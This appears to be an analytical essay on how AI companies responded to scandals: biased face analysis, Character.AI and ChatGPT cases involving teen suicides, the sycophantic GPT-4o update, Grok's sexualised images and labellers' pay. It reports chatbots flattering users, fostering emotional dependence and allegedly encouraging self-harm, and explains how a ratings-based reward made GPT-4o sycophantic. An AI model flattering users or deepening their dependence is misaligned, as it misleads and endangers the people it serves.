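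The comparison has a serious gap because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. They may have been improving too, from a worse start. The companies also weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and the three named companies may have been planning new versions anyway. But those three couldn't have trained their programs on the test photographs, because they had no access to them. Publicity probably sped up the fixes, though five companies are too few to say by how much.

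The repair was also unusually convenient. A program that makes fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women is more accurate, so the companies gave up nothing by fixing it. They fixed only what the researchers had measured. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM also caused a new problem by building a more diverse set of training photographs from Flickr pictures whose subjects had never agreed to this use.

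Companies made more drastic decisions in June 2020, after mass protests against racism in the United States. IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law. The audit had led companies to correct their programs, but it took a much larger political event to make them restrict or end sales.

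### From one lawsuit to a ban on teenagers

Emotional dependence on chatbots is harder to address through public pressure, because fixing it may make the product less attractive. Sycophancy tests such as the one Ren and colleagues ran had provided an early warning by 2024, but companies made the first large product changes after a death.

Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to invented personalities, alleging that a chatbot had prompted him to kill himself, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. She filed the suit in October 2024. The same day, Character Technologies introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.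 Engineers could hardly have built these changes in a day, so the work must have started before the filing. The suit may have affected only when the company announced them, although the death and the prospect of a suit could have prompted the work.

A year later, Character.AI went much further. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, with a two-hour daily limit until then, and that it would introduce age checks (Fortune, 2025). The company said it was responding to concerns from regulators, safety experts and parents. Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, lists the ban as applying from 25 November.

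This product change was a sacrifice for the company, which withdrew its main feature from a whole age group that liked it. In a Common Sense Media survey cited by K-12 Dive, one in three teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships. Character.AI also promised to launch and fund the AI Safety Lab, an independent research nonprofit. The lab's stated subject is safety for AI entertainment in general, which may or may not include how the company's own chatbots affect lonely people.

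In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, including Garcia's (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Settling spares the companies a verdict, and it means outsiders may never see the internal documents that would show what the companies knew and when.

### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI made its first big change before any family had sued it over a suicide. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update led the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the causes in unusual detail.

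In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the frank answer scores higher. If users' ratings make up 40 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66, so the model learns to flatter.

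OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. A small number of users tried the update and liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, and it went ahead. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, rather than people who enjoy flattery. A company that judges a model by whether people like it will count early signs of dependence as success.

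OpenAI fixed the sycophancy in GPT‑4o within days. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started restoring the old version on Monday. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Going back was easy because the earlier version still existed, and the complaints came from customers.

OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy to its pre-release checks and would block a launch over a model's behaviour or personality even when users' ratings looked good. The company already had research on emotional reliance but had not turned it into a test that could stop a launch.

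### Suicides, states and consumer law

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the next month. In October, it estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Even if ChatGPT still had only the 500 million weekly users it had in April, 0.15 per cent would be 750,000 people a week. Few companies volunteer a figure that plaintiffs could so easily quote, though it measures distress among users, not harm that ChatGPT caused.

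In another suit, from 2026, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to the suicide of her daughter, who had confided in it the night she died (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In August, the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The same month, the states and Meta reached a settlement over children's safety on social media. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts it at $18 billion, which is large enough to concern any company with teenage users.

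Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general, so concern about chatbots extends beyond the party that usually favours regulation. The coalition is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. On the same day, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four private suits, adding to about a dozen earlier ones. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law (2026)).

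The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They cite the products' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company meant to build dependence. In Deborah Stone's terms, the states are replacing an inadvertent story with an intentional one. OpenAI's frank account of April 2025 could help them, because the company wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy "for a while" before the launch.

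Charging OpenAI with deception also avoids the difficulty of proving causation, which protects companies from many other claims. A family has to connect a chatbot's words to the death of one person, who may already have been ill. A state suing over false advertising generally has to prove only that the company misled consumers. The drawback is that a company can also reduce this risk by promising less, without making its products safer. If the states win on this point, lawyers may advise developers to say less about safety in public.

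OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including break reminders, and wants rules for the whole industry. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law nationally, confirmed the same month that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, so its inquiry covers more than emotional dependence.

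Over these two years, the two companies responded mostly with product changes, less with tests, and least with published research, so a count of papers would miss most of what they did. They did far more for teenagers than for adults. Companies can add age limits without changing the product for most paying customers. Age limits also suit plaintiffs, because people rarely blame a 14-year-old for trusting a chatbot. Adults who become dependent have no obvious legal claim, and they benefit only if the tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance work.

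### Images that prove their own case

People could see the harm from the chatbot Grok without an expert to explain it. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, gave all Grok users tools for making and editing images. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how, by January, people were using ordinary photographs from the internet to make sexualised pictures of women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly children. Victims could recognise themselves, and the pictures were evidence of the harm. Musk's companies owned both the model and X, the social network on which the pictures spread, so they could hardly blame a supplier.

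Within weeks, Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and other countries opened or widened investigations. The company then limited image tools to paying users, which Virginia later alleged in a complaint "simply made that generation profitable". The company also announced in January that it was stopping users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that a separate app and website still allowed this. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform.

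The clearest of these harms got a halting response even though a remedy existed. Virginia says that most major developers had designed their products so that nobody could make sexualised images with them. But xAI had advertised Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, and Virginia alleges that it marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. A filter may be cheap to build, but it could make a product sold on its permissiveness much less appealing. Virginia's claims are allegations in a lawsuit. xAI says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police.

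xAI and a British MP are asking courts to adopt opposing views of who is to blame when Grok produces abusive material. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first suit against a user (Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Later that month, the MP, Jess Asato, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, which had produced sexualised images of her (Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Who is to blame determines whether xAI has to change the model or only help the police.

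Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026 under their consumer-protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so if a court counted a million images as separate violations, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. Both complaints rely heavily on investigative journalism, including coverage that had not persuaded the company to fix the problem in January.

### A scandal about wages

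In an earlier scandal, *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Sama, the contractor that employed them, had already ended that contract and said it was leaving this kind of work.

Developers' public documents have changed little since the article. Most of the release reports that Reuel and colleagues examined came out after it, yet few mentioned labour, and the leading developers' risk frameworks don't cover it. Companies may have improved contracts without announcing it.

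Developers neglect labellers' pay because labellers have no way to put pressure on them. The labellers' contracts are with another company, in a country where the developer may have no office. When that contractor withdraws, public criticism no longer has a target, and the workers may lose their jobs. The expense of better pay doesn't explain the neglect. If a developer relied on 5,000 full-time labellers, each working 2,000 hours a year, paying them $5 more an hour would cost $50 million, or 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion.

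### What the cases have in common

Four features seem to make developers more likely to respond to a harm: a victim the public can identify, one clearly responsible firm, a plausible legal claim and a cheap remedy. The entries below are judgements rather than measurements.

| Case | Identifiable victim | One responsible firm | Legal claim | Cheap remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Groups, not individuals | Yes, for each program | Little used | Yes, and it improved the product | Large improvement within eight months |
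| Flattering GPT-4o update | No | Yes | None at the time | Yes | Withdrawal in days, new tests |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Yes | Usually | Yes, but cause is hard to prove | For teenagers | Age limits, parental controls, new tests |
| Grok images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Technically, but it removed a selling point | Partial limits, then state suits |
| Data labelling | Rarely named | No | Weak against the developer | Yes | Little visible change |

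No single feature of a scandal is necessary for a company to act. IBM and Microsoft fixed their programs although no individual had come forward as a victim, and OpenAI withdrew its update without a lawsuit. In both cases, the repair was quick and didn't conflict much with what the company sold. Victims and lawsuits seem to matter most when a company has a reason to resist a change. Character.AI banned teenagers from its main feature only after a year of litigation and pressure from regulators.

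The four features are not sufficient either, as the Grok case shows. It involved an identifiable victim, an obvious defendant, a legal claim and a technical fix that rivals already used, yet reporters were still finding explicit images five months after the outcry. A fifth condition is that the harm is separate from what the company sells. That is also why chatbot makers have accepted limits for teenagers more readily than they have accepted making their products less engaging for everyone.

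The table includes only well-known cases. It leaves out harms that had the same features but never caused a scandal, so it can't show how often the features lead to a response. A stronger test would start from a list of incidents, score each for the features before looking at what happened next, and then count product changes.

### Attention after the peak

Downs expected a surge of public alarm to turn into boredom once people saw what a solution would require, after which the issue would get little attention for a long time. The labelling scandal fits this pattern best. It faded within months, and the people still working on the issue are mostly outside the companies, such as those at the institute that helps labellers publish their own accounts.

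Even Downs thought an issue keeps more attention after its peak than it had before the peak. Peters and Hogwood tested this with 2,071 changes in the organisation of the American government between 1933 and 1982. In five policy areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity fell after the peak but averaged 66 per cent more than before it. Much of the later activity replaced or merged existing bodies. In commerce, such replacements rose from 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s. Once a government runs a programme, nobody has to argue that it should deal with the subject, and the staff and the people they serve will resist cuts.

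Housing doesn't fit this pattern. It also peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five. According to the study's table, housing had 16 changes in the 1930s and an average of about 16 a decade after the peak, so it returned to roughly its earlier level after the surge.

AI bias has followed a similar course to those five areas. The alarm of 2018 to 2020 has passed, and developers now describe their bias tests in less detail. Large developers still run the tests, though, and some American cities still restrict face recognition. A company can stop publishing a test result without anyone's approval, but a city council has to vote to repeal a ban.

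Attention to dependence and self-harm has not yet faded. Two years after Garcia's suit, more governments were pursuing chatbot makers than ever. Downs's fourth stage should have begun by then, especially since break-ins by AI agents and the warnings that followed dominated the news in September 2026. But the states sued a few weeks later and added the newer issue to their complaints. Iowa's suit contains a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

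Lawsuits explain much of this persistence because they continue whether or not the public stays interested. Their filings and hearings give reporters new events to cover, and California judges have combined many of the private suits into one proceeding that new plaintiffs can join. Almost three years passed between the states' suits against Meta and the settlement. Laws also help. In October 2025, California required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and gave people injured by a violation the right to sue.

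Safeguards that companies set up themselves are less likely to last. OpenAI will probably keep its sycophancy test, since the test is inexpensive to run and dropping it would look terrible in court. But outsiders can't see whether a bad result has ever blocked a launch. Teams are even easier to drop than tests, as the dispute over whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team suggests.

Two years is also a short time to judge a cycle that Downs said takes years. If OpenAI settles as Character.AI did, there will be fewer hearings and filings, and the tests will depend on the company's own interest in them. One way to see whether the tests last would be to check whether OpenAI's system cards still report results for emotional reliance two years after the last big lawsuit ends.
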